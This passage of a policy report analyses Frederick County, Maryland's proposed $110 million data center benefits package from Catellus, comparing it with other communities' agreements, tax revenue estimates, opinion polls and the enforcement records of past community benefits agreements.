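| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | NorthPoint, for Amazon | $10,000 per household | Unclear | Offered |

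NorthPoint's offer in Hazle Township would reach $110 million only if the township had 11,000 households, which is probably more than it has. Some packages have several parts, so a single figure can understate them. For example, the Arizona Daily Star reported that the developer Beale Infrastructure promised a further $10 million for community projects in later phases of Project Blue in Pima County, Arizona.

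Lancaster's package was smaller, but it included limits that Frederick's offer lacked and that a ranking by dollars leaves out. According to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, the data centers there cannot be louder than existing background noise at nearby homes and parks. Generators can be tested only in the daytime, and never on Sundays or federal holidays. Some Frederick residents had also wanted limits on testing times. The Lancaster agreement also requires clean electricity, with penalties payable to a city environmental fund if the data centers use other sources.

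### How the ranking changes with the definition

Frederick's offer compares better or worse with other deals depending on which kinds of money are counted. Frederick County's *Community Benefits Subcommittee Recommendations*, which fed into the 2024 workgroup report, treated taxes and negotiated benefits as separate tools.

Officials sometimes present ordinary tax revenue as a benefit of a deal. Birmingham's article includes LaPorte, Indiana, which expects $1 billion in taxes over 30 years from a Microsoft project, and Henrico County, Virginia, which used $60 million of data center revenue for a housing trust. Neither sum is a gift from a developer. If taxes counted, Frederick's total would exceed LaPorte's, because even the lowest estimate of the campus's taxes, $41 million a year, comes to more than $1.2 billion over 30 years.

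Some governments reduce a company's taxes and accept a negotiated payment instead. Google offered Osage County, Oklahoma, such a payment of a few hundred thousand dollars a year, a county commissioner told Hoplamazian. Part of Hobart's $200 million could also replace taxes, since Birmingham does not explain how Amazon's taxes there work. If more than $90 million of it did, the rest would be smaller than Frederick's package. Jasper County's package would probably still be larger than Frederick's, because Birmingham lists the county's $1 billion in expected tax revenue separately from its benefits.

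Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers* counts $11 million that Meta put into water infrastructure in Altoona, Iowa, as a community benefit, along with a similar $10 million that De Soto, Kansas, is seeking. Residents may gain from better pipes, but a data center that uses water needs them anyway. Counting such spending in Frederick would raise the total by whatever Catellus spent on the reclaimed water system.

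Jasper County's upfront $98 million is slightly less than Frederick's $110 million, so Frederick could rank first among one-time payments if Hobart's money arrives in stages. But Catellus might also have paid Frederick in stages.

Per square foot, Catellus offered about a quarter of what the City of St. Louis negotiated for a data center. St. Louis negotiated $30 for every approved square foot, which implies a building of about 500,000 square feet. Catellus offered $110 million for a campus of 14.1 million square feet, or about $7.80 per square foot. At the St. Louis rate, the offer would have been $423 million. St. Louis was in a stronger bargaining position, though, because it was still deciding whether to permit the project, while Frederick had already approved much of its campus.

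Saline did far worse on a similar measure. The $10 million donation it received is about 0.02 percent of the data center's $43 billion cost. Saline Township, a separate local government, negotiated a few million dollars more.

The claim that Frederick's package was the largest is therefore probably wrong unless it is limited to one-time payments. A safer claim is that the package was among the largest publicly known and several times larger than most.

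### How much tax the campus might pay

Frederick County does not appear to have published its own estimate of tax revenue from the finished campus. In 2023, Government Technology's *Quantum Center Could Bring $41M in Tax Revenue to County* reported that the county's economic development director did not answer when asked whether the county had one.

The widely quoted figure of $215 million a year comes from the developer's side. Conduit Street attributed it to Catellus, which cited an economic analysis, and it matches the HR&A Advisors study of December 2025. Supporters of the overlay had already used the figure in a form letter to the council dated 20 November 2025, which Frederick County (2025) published.

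The other estimates range widely:

| Source | What it covers | County revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sage Policy Group, 2023 | Whole campus, property and income tax | $41 million |
| MuniCap, 2023, higher estimate | Whole campus, property tax only | $60 million |
| Catellus, 2026 | Whole campus, taxes and fees | $215 million |
| Aligned, 2025 | Its own four buildings | $32.5 million |
| Rowan | Its own three sites | $19 million |

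The lowest figure comes from Sage Policy Group's *The Economic Impact of a Data Center Development in Frederick County* (2023), which the Maryland Tech Council paid for. Sage assumed 16 million square feet of buildings and described its assumptions as extremely conservative. Of the county revenue it estimated, $37.7 million was property tax on land and buildings and $3.2 million was income tax.

The closest thing to an official estimate is MuniCap's *Frederick County Data Center Tax Revenue Analysis* (2023), a consultant's presentation on the county's website. MuniCap first used Sage's assumption that assessors would value the buildings at $223 per square foot. At that rate, 16 million square feet would be assessed at about $3.6 billion, and the county's tax of $1.06 per $100 of value would raise the same $37.7 million. MuniCap also calculated the revenue at $352 per square foot, based on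 a federal data center already in the county, and got $59.6 million.

Both studies assumed that assessors would tax only a "powered shell," the building without most of its equipment. Frederick County taxes real property (land and buildings) but not equipment such as servers, so the taxable value of the campus depends heavily on which equipment counts as part of the building.

The companies building there expect much higher values. Aligned's *Boost to Local Tax Base* (2025) puts the real property value of its campus at $2.01 billion. That is more than half of Sage and MuniCap's lower estimate for the entire development, even though Nature Forward attributes only 260 of the 2,400 megawatts of planned power demand to Aligned. Aligned may be counting cooling and electrical systems as part of its buildings, which would explain much of the difference.

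If the rest of the campus paid property tax at Aligned's rate per megawatt, the county would collect about $197 million a year. Aligned also expects its project to generate $11.2 million a year in indirect taxes, and including indirect taxes across the campus would bring the total to $300 million.

A similar calculation for Rowan Digital Infrastructure gives a lower result. The company projects $19 million a year from its Frederick developments, which cover 2.2 million square feet according to Sage Policy Group's *The Economic Impact of Three Rowan Digital Infrastructure Developments in Frederick County* (2024). At that rate, 17.4 million square feet would produce about $150 million a year.

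These calculations make the 2023 estimate of $41 million look too low. Aligned and Rowan together expect to generate $51.5 million on a small part of the site. But both companies have an interest in high forecasts, and Aligned's timetable has already slipped. It expected to start operating in 2026 and generate nearly $22 million for the county that year, but no data center on the campus was operating by June.

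Actual tax collections in Northern Virginia suggest that $215 million is possible but ambitious. Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) records $293.7 million from data centers in tax year 2024. The county had 44 completed data center buildings at the start of that year. Only $144.2 million of the total came from real property tax, because Prince William also taxes equipment. Without an equipment tax, Frederick would have to collect considerably more real property tax than Prince William did to reach $215 million.

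Income tax would remain a small part of the total even if the higher of two job projections is right. Catellus projects 9,800 ongoing jobs and Sage about 6,300 in the county, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

### Investment and tax breaks

In 2023, Sage estimated that total investment in the campus would approach $30 billion over about 15 years. The buildings would cost about $2 billion, and most of the rest would be spent on equipment. That estimate may now be far too low. The Saline project costs $43 billion for 2.2 million square feet, more than ten times as much per square foot as Sage assumed for Frederick.

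A state exemption created in 2020 lets buyers of that equipment avoid Maryland sales tax. Discover Frederick's *Data Centers*, a page promoting the county to businesses, says the exemption can last up to 20 years for companies that create new full-time jobs. Some descriptions of the program give ten years, which appears to be the basic term. The exemption was still in force in April 2026, according to Sage Policy Group (2026), although Governor Moore has since said he wants to repeal it.

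There appears to be no published estimate of what the exemption is worth to the Frederick campus, but Sage's figures allow a rough one. Sage put total investment at nearly $30 billion or, more cautiously, at more than $25 billion. Subtracting the cost of the buildings leaves about $23 billion to $28 billion for equipment. At Maryland's standard 6 percent sales tax rate, the exemption would save the companies between $1.4 billion and $1.7 billion, or at least 12 times the value of the benefits package.

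This calculation assumes that all the equipment qualifies and that the companies would have bought it in Maryland even without the exemption. If they would have built in Virginia instead, the state gave up much less. But the calculation also leaves out replacement servers, which companies buy regularly. The state bears the cost of the exemption, while the county would have received the $110 million.

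The companies also save money because the county has no equipment tax. MuniCap estimated that a tax of $1.80 to $2.00 per $100 of value would raise $67 million to $74 million a year. At $1.80, its assumptions about equipment value would produce $167 million. The published figure is exactly 40 percent of that, presumably to allow for equipment losing value with age. Comparable rates at the time were $1.74 in Montgomery County, $2.17 in neighboring Washington County and $4.20 in Loudoun County.

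MuniCap estimated that an equipment tax would bring in more than $110 million in less than two years once the campus was complete. Catellus's promised support for such a tax could therefore have been worth more than all seven payments together.

### The package as a share of the taxes

The comparison below uses $41 million and $215 million a year as the low and high estimates. It assumes that Catellus would have paid exactly $110 million, that the campus reaches full size, and that tax rates stay the same. It ignores inflation and interest.

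The last two rows also account for the years it takes to build the campus, using Sage's timetable, in which 8 percent of the campus opens each year and the last part opens in the thirteenth year. The first eight years would then bring in 2.88 times the full annual amount, and the first 13 years 7.24 times. For simplicity, the agreement is assumed to start in the year the first data centers open.

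| Measure | Low tax estimate | High tax estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Package in months of tax from the finished campus | 32 months | 6 months |
| Package spread over 8 years ($13.75 million a year), as a share of annual tax | 34 percent | 6 percent |
| Package spread over 13 years ($8.46 million a year), as a share of annual tax | 21 percent | 4 percent |
| Tax received in the first 8 years | $118 million | $619 million |
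| Tax received in the first 13 years | $297 million | $1.56 billion |

The package equals 0.37 percent of the $30 billion investment. The share would be smaller if equipment now costs more than Sage assumed.

The offer might also have reduced the county's tax revenue, because Catellus proposed building about 3.3 million square feet less. The company cited $215 million a year in tax revenue when it made the offer, but the same figure had been in use ten months earlier, before it announced any cut. If that figure was based on the full 17.4 million square feet, a proportional reduction would lower it to about $174 million. The county would then lose nearly $41 million a year, which over three years would exceed the entire $110 million package.

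At Sage's much lower rate of tax per square foot, the loss would be about $8 million a year and would cancel out the package in 13 years. There would be no loss if Catellus was never going to build the last 3.3 million square feet, and only a small one if companies fitted the same equipment into fewer buildings. Many residents wanted a smaller campus, and the county presented the cut and the payments as two separate gains. But the lost taxes may have offset part of the payments in the county's budget.

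### Whether $110 million was a lot

Supporters of the deal could point out that the payments came on top of taxes, as Conduit Street noted. Buildings that already had approval would pay property tax with or without an agreement, so the package matters even though the taxes are larger. On the low estimate, it would have nearly doubled what the county received from the campus in the first eight years.

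Most of the package would have gone to the Adamstown area, which bears most of the disruption, whereas the council can spend tax revenue anywhere in the county.

Critics could reply that a one-time payment looks large mainly because few people know what a data center campus is worth. Catellus and its buyers stood to gain eight years of secure zoning on a project worth tens of billions of dollars. The Federation of American Scientists warns that tax breaks for data centers can outweigh the financial benefits a community receives. That looks true of the Frederick campus if the state's lost sales tax is counted. It is less clear for the county alone, which does not pay for that exemption.

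The critics' argument is a good reason to bargain for more, but it does not show that the county was better off keeping its zoning powers and getting no money.

The DeForest negotiations suggest that Frederick could also have asked for a guaranteed minimum taxable value. According to Wisconsin Watch, QTS would have guaranteed DeForest a taxable value of $1.2 billion, worth about $12 million a year to the village, schools and other local bodies. The published terms of the Frederick offer included no such minimum, so the county would have carried the risk that the campus paid far less tax than Catellus projected. A guarantee at the level of MuniCap's higher estimate would have secured about $60 million a year once the campus was complete, exceeding the seven payments combined within two years.

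## Do such packages win approval, and are the promises kept?

*Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, is the most detailed study of data center benefits agreements. It compares ten agreements, although its online summary still gives an earlier count of eight. The guide came out on 10 September 2026, four days before Frederick County rejected Catellus's offer.

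Not all ten are signed contracts. The guide describes the Frederick draft as executed, but the county had only put it out for comment. For Warrenton, Missouri, the researchers worked from a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement, and they note that St. Louis may still be negotiating some terms. The other seven are from Lancaster, Pennsylvania; Cedar Rapids, Iowa; Pima County, Arizona; Marysville, Ohio; DeKalb, Illinois; Festus, Missouri; and El Paso, Texas.

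### How the researchers found the agreements

The Federation of American Scientists explained in August that the researchers began with blog posts about benefits agreements from institutions such as the Brookings Institution and Columbia University. They then searched local news for the projects and filed public records requests for contracts that were not online. Only Lancaster's contract calls itself a community benefits agreement. The others have titles such as "development agreement," and the researchers included them because they serve a similar purpose.

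This method finds completed deals that reporters noticed. It misses secret deals and failed negotiations such as the one in DeForest, Wisconsin. Nearly every package in the guide won approval, so the guide can't show how often such packages succeed in winning it.

The study also can't show whether developers keep their promises, because it compared what the contracts say, not what happened afterward. Many of the contracts run for 10 to 20 years. Several people interviewed for the study did not know of any data center that had ever closed, so nobody has tested the clauses on closure.

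### What the agreements promise and leave out

| Subject | Agreements that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | 10 |
| Taxes | 9 |
| Reporting and transparency | 9 |
| Remedies for a breach | 9 |
| Transfer to other companies | 9 |
| Payments to the community | 8 |
| Public works such as roads | 8 |
| Employment | 7 |
| Energy | 6 |
| Water | 6 |
| Noise | 5 |
| Lighting | 3 |
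| Electronic waste | 2 |

An agreement can mention a topic without promising much about it. El Paso's agreement counts under energy but has no limit on consumption and no efficiency standard. DeKalb's counts under transparency, but it treats building plans as confidential and gives the developer time to redact records before the city releases them. Firm environmental limits are less common than the table suggests. Lancaster's agreement has one of the clearest, a cap of 20,000 gallons of water a day.

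Most of the entries under taxes are tax breaks for the developer. In Cedar Rapids, the data center company QTS will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project, while the city gives back an estimated $529 million in property tax, about 29 times as much. In Festus, the developer owes $40 million over ten years, but only if it receives a tax break on its equipment. Describing these payments as a gain without subtracting the tax break is misleading, though such a deal can still be good for a city if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere.

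The guide concludes that none of the agreements has binding employment requirements. This seems too strong, since the guide also reports that El Paso can reduce the developer's tax rebate if the project creates too few jobs, and that Warrenton's developer owes extra payments if it misses its target of 70 jobs.

### What the guide adds about Frederick

The guide also describes parts of the Frederick draft that the county's public summary left out. The draft would have cut the campus's maximum allocation of drinking water from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000, the promised 80 percent reduction. The county would have designed and built the reclaimed water system, and Catellus would have reimbursed the county for the cost in addition to its $110 million.

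The new system could have supplied up to 5.3 million gallons a day for cooling. With the remaining drinking water, the campus could have used up to 5.6 million gallons a day, nearly four times its existing drinking water allocation. It might never have needed that much, but the draft allowed for more water use overall.

Catellus also agreed to keep noise at the edge of the property to 55 decibels, the limit the county's workgroup had recommended. According to the guide, the industrial zoning would have allowed 70.

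### How many projects local opposition has stopped

At least three groups count data center projects that run into local opposition. One is Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that opponents blocked or delayed. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the group's total for 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its second-quarter figures.

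Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. Johnson (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, also tracks projects that opponents stopped.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Unclear | $156 billion |
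| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Canceled | Unclear | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

These totals are rough. Heatmap puts cancellations from July to September at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure for the same months. Heatmap considers its own numbers an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

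Such counts may also be too high. The consulting firm Exponent (2025) found that many of the delays in Data Center Watch's first report came from permitting or changes in regulation. Some companies had withdrawn a project and then proposed a similar one nearby.

Still, the trackers agree that opponents now stop many projects. Relae counted seven stopped projects in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Local governments stopped 11 of those 16, seven by refusing permission and four through zoning bans, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Developers withdrew the other five.

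Heatmap estimates that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were canceled. The published totals do not separate projects that offered benefits packages from those that did not, so nobody can tell from them whether packages make cancellation less likely.

### Whether payments change residents' minds

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61 percent of American adults oppose having a data center nearby, up 12 points from a survey in February and March 2026.

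The most direct survey question about money comes from the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. In June 2026, the institute surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate to "all local residents" would have to be for them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent of non-supporters would require more than $1 million.

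Frederick's package was worth far less than $10,000 per voter. Judging by the number of signatures a referendum needed, the county has about 223,000 registered voters, so $110 million comes to roughly $490 each. Paying every voter $10,000 would cost $2.2 billion.

This comparison probably makes Frederick's offer look weaker than it was. People can name any price in a survey, and some may have picked a high one as a protest. A developer doesn't need to win over everyone, and most of the Frederick money would have gone to the area around Adamstown. But the survey suggests that the financial value of a park and a fire engine is unlikely to change many minds by itself.

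The Rainey Center, a think tank, found a more encouraging result for developers. When it told voters about benefits such as infrastructure upgrades, community funds and local jobs, the share who became more supportive exceeded the share who became less supportive by 28 points. Voters who became more supportive could still be opposed, however, and because the question combined jobs with funds, the result does not isolate the effect of payments.

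Other surveys suggest the kind of benefit matters. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 people in May 2026 which of several things they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. About 59 percent chose higher energy or water prices, 27 percent chose jobs, and 27 percent chose tax revenue. Only $5 million of the Frederick package, for community solar, was meant to lower bills.

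The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes an analysis by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere of a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who expected it to raise them. The estimated effect fell by about half once he accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life then mattered more than any other factor. These are correlations, and opponents of a project may expect the worst of it in every respect.

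Some opposition has little to do with the local project. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment comparing reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People seemed to judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but to judge data centers by their opinion of the whole AI industry. Local officials also told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints about noise or air pollution had turned into blanket opposition within a year. A developer can't do much to change residents' opinions of AI by paying for local measures such as sound barriers.

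### A refusal in Fredericksburg

Fredericksburg, Virginia, which is unrelated to Frederick County, turned down a large package three weeks before Fitzwater did. An affiliate of the developer Penzance wanted the city to rezone about 83 acres beside Interstate 95 for two data centers. The hearing began on the evening of 25 August 2026 and ran past midnight. The city council then rejected the rezoning and taller buildings in separate 7 to 0 votes, despite a projected $23.4 million in tax revenue (Kiser, 2026, *No Byte Tonight*).

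In Virginia, a developer who wants a rezoning can make binding promises called proffers. Since December, the developer had raised its cash proffers from just over $1 million to just over $40 million. It had also halved the project to 1 million square feet, dropped water cooling, and moved the generators to the side facing the highway. Its lawyer said he had never seen such proffers for a data center or industrial project.

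The cash came to about $40 per square foot, roughly five times what Catellus offered in Frederick. Council members praised the proffers but objected to the location, which was outside the district the city had mapped for data centers in 2025. The Planning Commission had already voted 7 to 0 twice to recommend refusal.

This is good evidence that an offer of money can fail to win approval even when it comes with a smaller project. It is weaker evidence about Frederick, because the Catellus campus is inside the zone the county chose for data centers. A package may have a better chance when officials have already accepted the site and are negotiating conditions.

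### An approval in Cedar Rapids

The Cedar Rapids council approved a deal with QTS that already included the benefits. Besides the fund, the company committed to invest at least $750 million. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) uses the city as an example and argues that the most durable agreements give residents specific gains they can identify.

The fund may have helped, but it seems unlikely to have decided the vote. It comes to about $900,000 a year over 20 years, which is small compared with the investment and the taxes the city expected to keep. QTS may have offered more in DeForest, where its project still failed.

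A more recent approval, in Temple, Texas, is just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, the council approved a $38.5 million infrastructure deal and a tax break for a data center by Rowan, which is also building in Frederick. Williams (2026) reports in *Temple council approves Rowan data center tax break, $38M investment deal* that residents who had fought the project for months kept opposing it afterward. The deal may have won over officials, but it did not persuade those residents.

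Even many such cases would not prove that money decided the outcome. Officials who approve a project usually have other reasons, such as tax revenue, and might have approved it without a package. Developers also tend to offer more where they expect strong opposition, so large packages could appear to cause refusals that the opposition caused. Packages often come with changes to the project, as in Fredericksburg, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the money.

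Better evidence would come from comparing similar projects in places with similar opposition, some with packages and some without. Secrecy makes this difficult, because researchers would need to know about the offers that failed.

### An agreement that a developer largely kept

Data center agreements are too new to have much of a record, so older projects are the best guide to whether developers keep their promises. The World Resources Institute traces community benefits agreements to commercial real estate in cities, and two of the best known are for sports arenas.

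In 2001, a developer wanted to build hotels, theaters and housing beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles, in the district now called L.A. Live. It signed a contract with the Figueroa Corridor Coalition for Economic Justice, an alliance of about 30 neighborhood groups and labor unions. The developer promised at least $1 million for parks, affordable homes equal to 20 percent of the housing it built, and a program to hire local people. It also accepted a goal that 70 percent of permanent jobs would pay a living wage. In return, the coalition supported the project.

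The developer paid for park improvements and helped finance affordable housing in nearby neighborhoods. The results on jobs are harder to judge, because the wage figure was a goal and many of the employers were the developer's tenants. But the coalition had negotiated the contract itself and could sue to enforce it, so the developer had a reason to keep its promises.

### An agreement that a developer broke

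Atlantic Yards, a plan for an arena and apartment towers in Brooklyn, went much worse. In 2005 the developer, Forest City Ratner, signed an agreement with eight community groups, some of which received money from the company. The developer promised that 2,250 of the 4,500 rental apartments would be affordable, and that it would provide job training and an independent monitor of its compliance.

The arena opened in 2012, but the developer never hired the monitor. Housing fell so far behind that in 2014 New York State negotiated a new deadline of May 2025 for the affordable apartments, with damages of $2,000 a month for each one not finished by then. The project then passed to another company, which defaulted on its loans.

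When the deadline arrived, 876 of the 2,250 apartments were still unbuilt. The damages should have been about $1.75 million a month, but state officials held off collecting them while they looked for a new developer to finish the project. Even a clear deadline with a fixed penalty had little effect while the state was unwilling to enforce it.

### The terms that matter most

The two arena projects suggest that one important thing to check in a data center agreement is who can sue to enforce it. In Los Angeles, residents' organizations could enforce the contract. Data center developers mostly sign with local governments, so residents have to rely on officials who may want to stay on good terms with the company.

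The Frederick draft would also have let the county move money between projects without changing the agreement. This could have been useful if, for example, the school needed less than $30 million. But Adamstown residents could not have counted on getting the school, park and fire engine named in the announcement.

Deadlines should come early, while the developer still needs something. Forest City Ratner had its arena long before it owed most of the apartments. Festus has a clear timetable of $3 million a year for five years, then $5 million a year for five more. Pima County's agreement also includes dollar figures, but only as projections, and the developer decides whether to spend the money.

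**Security for payment** protects a community if the developer runs out of money. Lancaster's developer must provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. Marysville can recover up to three years of taxes if a data center stops operating for more than a year, and a claim on the property secures that right. Frederick's county code would have required a financial guarantee for public buildings, but apparently not for payments such as the farmland money.

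People learn of breaches through **reporting**. Lancaster's developer must report its energy use every year, and St. Louis's terms require annual reports on electricity, water and waste heat. Festus gets no regular reports on energy or water. In the Frederick draft, the main reporting duty fell on the county, which would have sent Catellus quarterly invoices and progress updates on the reclaimed water system.

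A clause binding later owners is especially important when a master developer such as Catellus signs the agreement. The Frederick draft was strong on this point because it bound later owners and required the county's written approval before Catellus could transfer its duties. Marysville's developer can transfer its duties to a range of other companies without seeking approval, and is then free of liability.

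The remedies for a breach also matter. Pima County can't ask a court to order the developer to do what it promised, and disputes about renewable energy go to non-binding mediation. In Frederick, a party in breach would have had 60 days to correct it. The other party could then have sought damages, but only after non-binding arbitration.

One clause in the Frederick draft heavily favored Catellus. If the county had changed its zoning to reduce what the company could build, the change would automatically have counted as a breach and suspended all of the company's deadlines. A future council that rezoned for a smaller campus could therefore have delayed the school and the park as well.

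### The case for benefits packages

In *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*, Howell (2026) found that some people in McLean County, Illinois, saw such agreements as a way to build trust, while others called them empty promises. Some evidence supports each view.

Supporters mainly argue that packages compensate a data center's neighbors, who live with its noise and traffic while its customers may live anywhere. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) argues that agreements can address public concerns and bring more benefits to affected communities. Malito, Ronda and Forman of the law firm Greenberg Traurig make a similar case in *Community Benefits Agreements Can Build Trust in Data Center Projects* (2026). Agreements could also fill a regulatory gap, because detailed federal rules on data centers are largely absent,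 as Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) points out.

Money from these packages often goes to someone other than the person who bears the cost. A new park doesn't compensate a homeowner whose house loses value. Festus dealt with this more directly through a buyout program that let certain owners within 1,000 feet of the site sell their homes. The Frederick package had no equivalent.

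### The case against them

Some critics see the packages as payment for consent. Officials are supposed to decide whether a site is suitable, and a large check could lead them to approve a bad one. Supporters can answer that governments routinely attach conditions to development, and that a project with existing rights may go ahead whether or not the developer pays. That answer is weaker where officials can still reject the project.

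A related complaint is that residents have too little say. Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits from a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order* cites an academic's finding that 25 of 31 Virginia communities with data centers had signed nondisclosure agreements. It calls for 90 days' notice and at least three public hearings before anyone discusses benefits. The public seems to share the concern. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 80 percent of 2,202 registered voters agreed in July that large technology companies have "too much power over local communities" in these negotiations. The poll asked whether people agreed with a one-sided statement, which probably raised the figure.

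Supporters can reply that secrecy is a problem with how agreements are negotiated, not with the idea of having one, and Brookings also wants residents involved. Frederick did publish its draft before accepting it, though ten days was a short time to study a contract that could have lasted 13 years.

Critics also worry that public services could come to depend on a developer. Warrenton's deal includes $45 million for the county sheriff's department and $30 million for emergency services, both spread over 15 years. The emergency services money depends partly on the state approving a tax exemption for the data center. A sheriff who relies on a company's payments may be reluctant to upset it, and the department could face a budget gap if the payments stop.

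A town with one large taxpayer depends on that company with or without a benefits agreement. But elected officials decide each year how to spend tax revenue, while a contract can tie a payment to a particular service for many years. One-time purchases such as Frederick's fire engine carry less risk, as long as the county can afford to run them.

The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that these agreements "pale in comparison to legislation" because each covers only one project. A noise law, for example, applies to every data center and doesn't depend on how well a county negotiates. But a general law can't easily require a company to renovate a school. Local officials who had used benefits agreements told the Federation of American Scientists that they needed both agreements and laws, because a contract can't fix a gap in the zoning code and the code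 can't include promises specific to one project.
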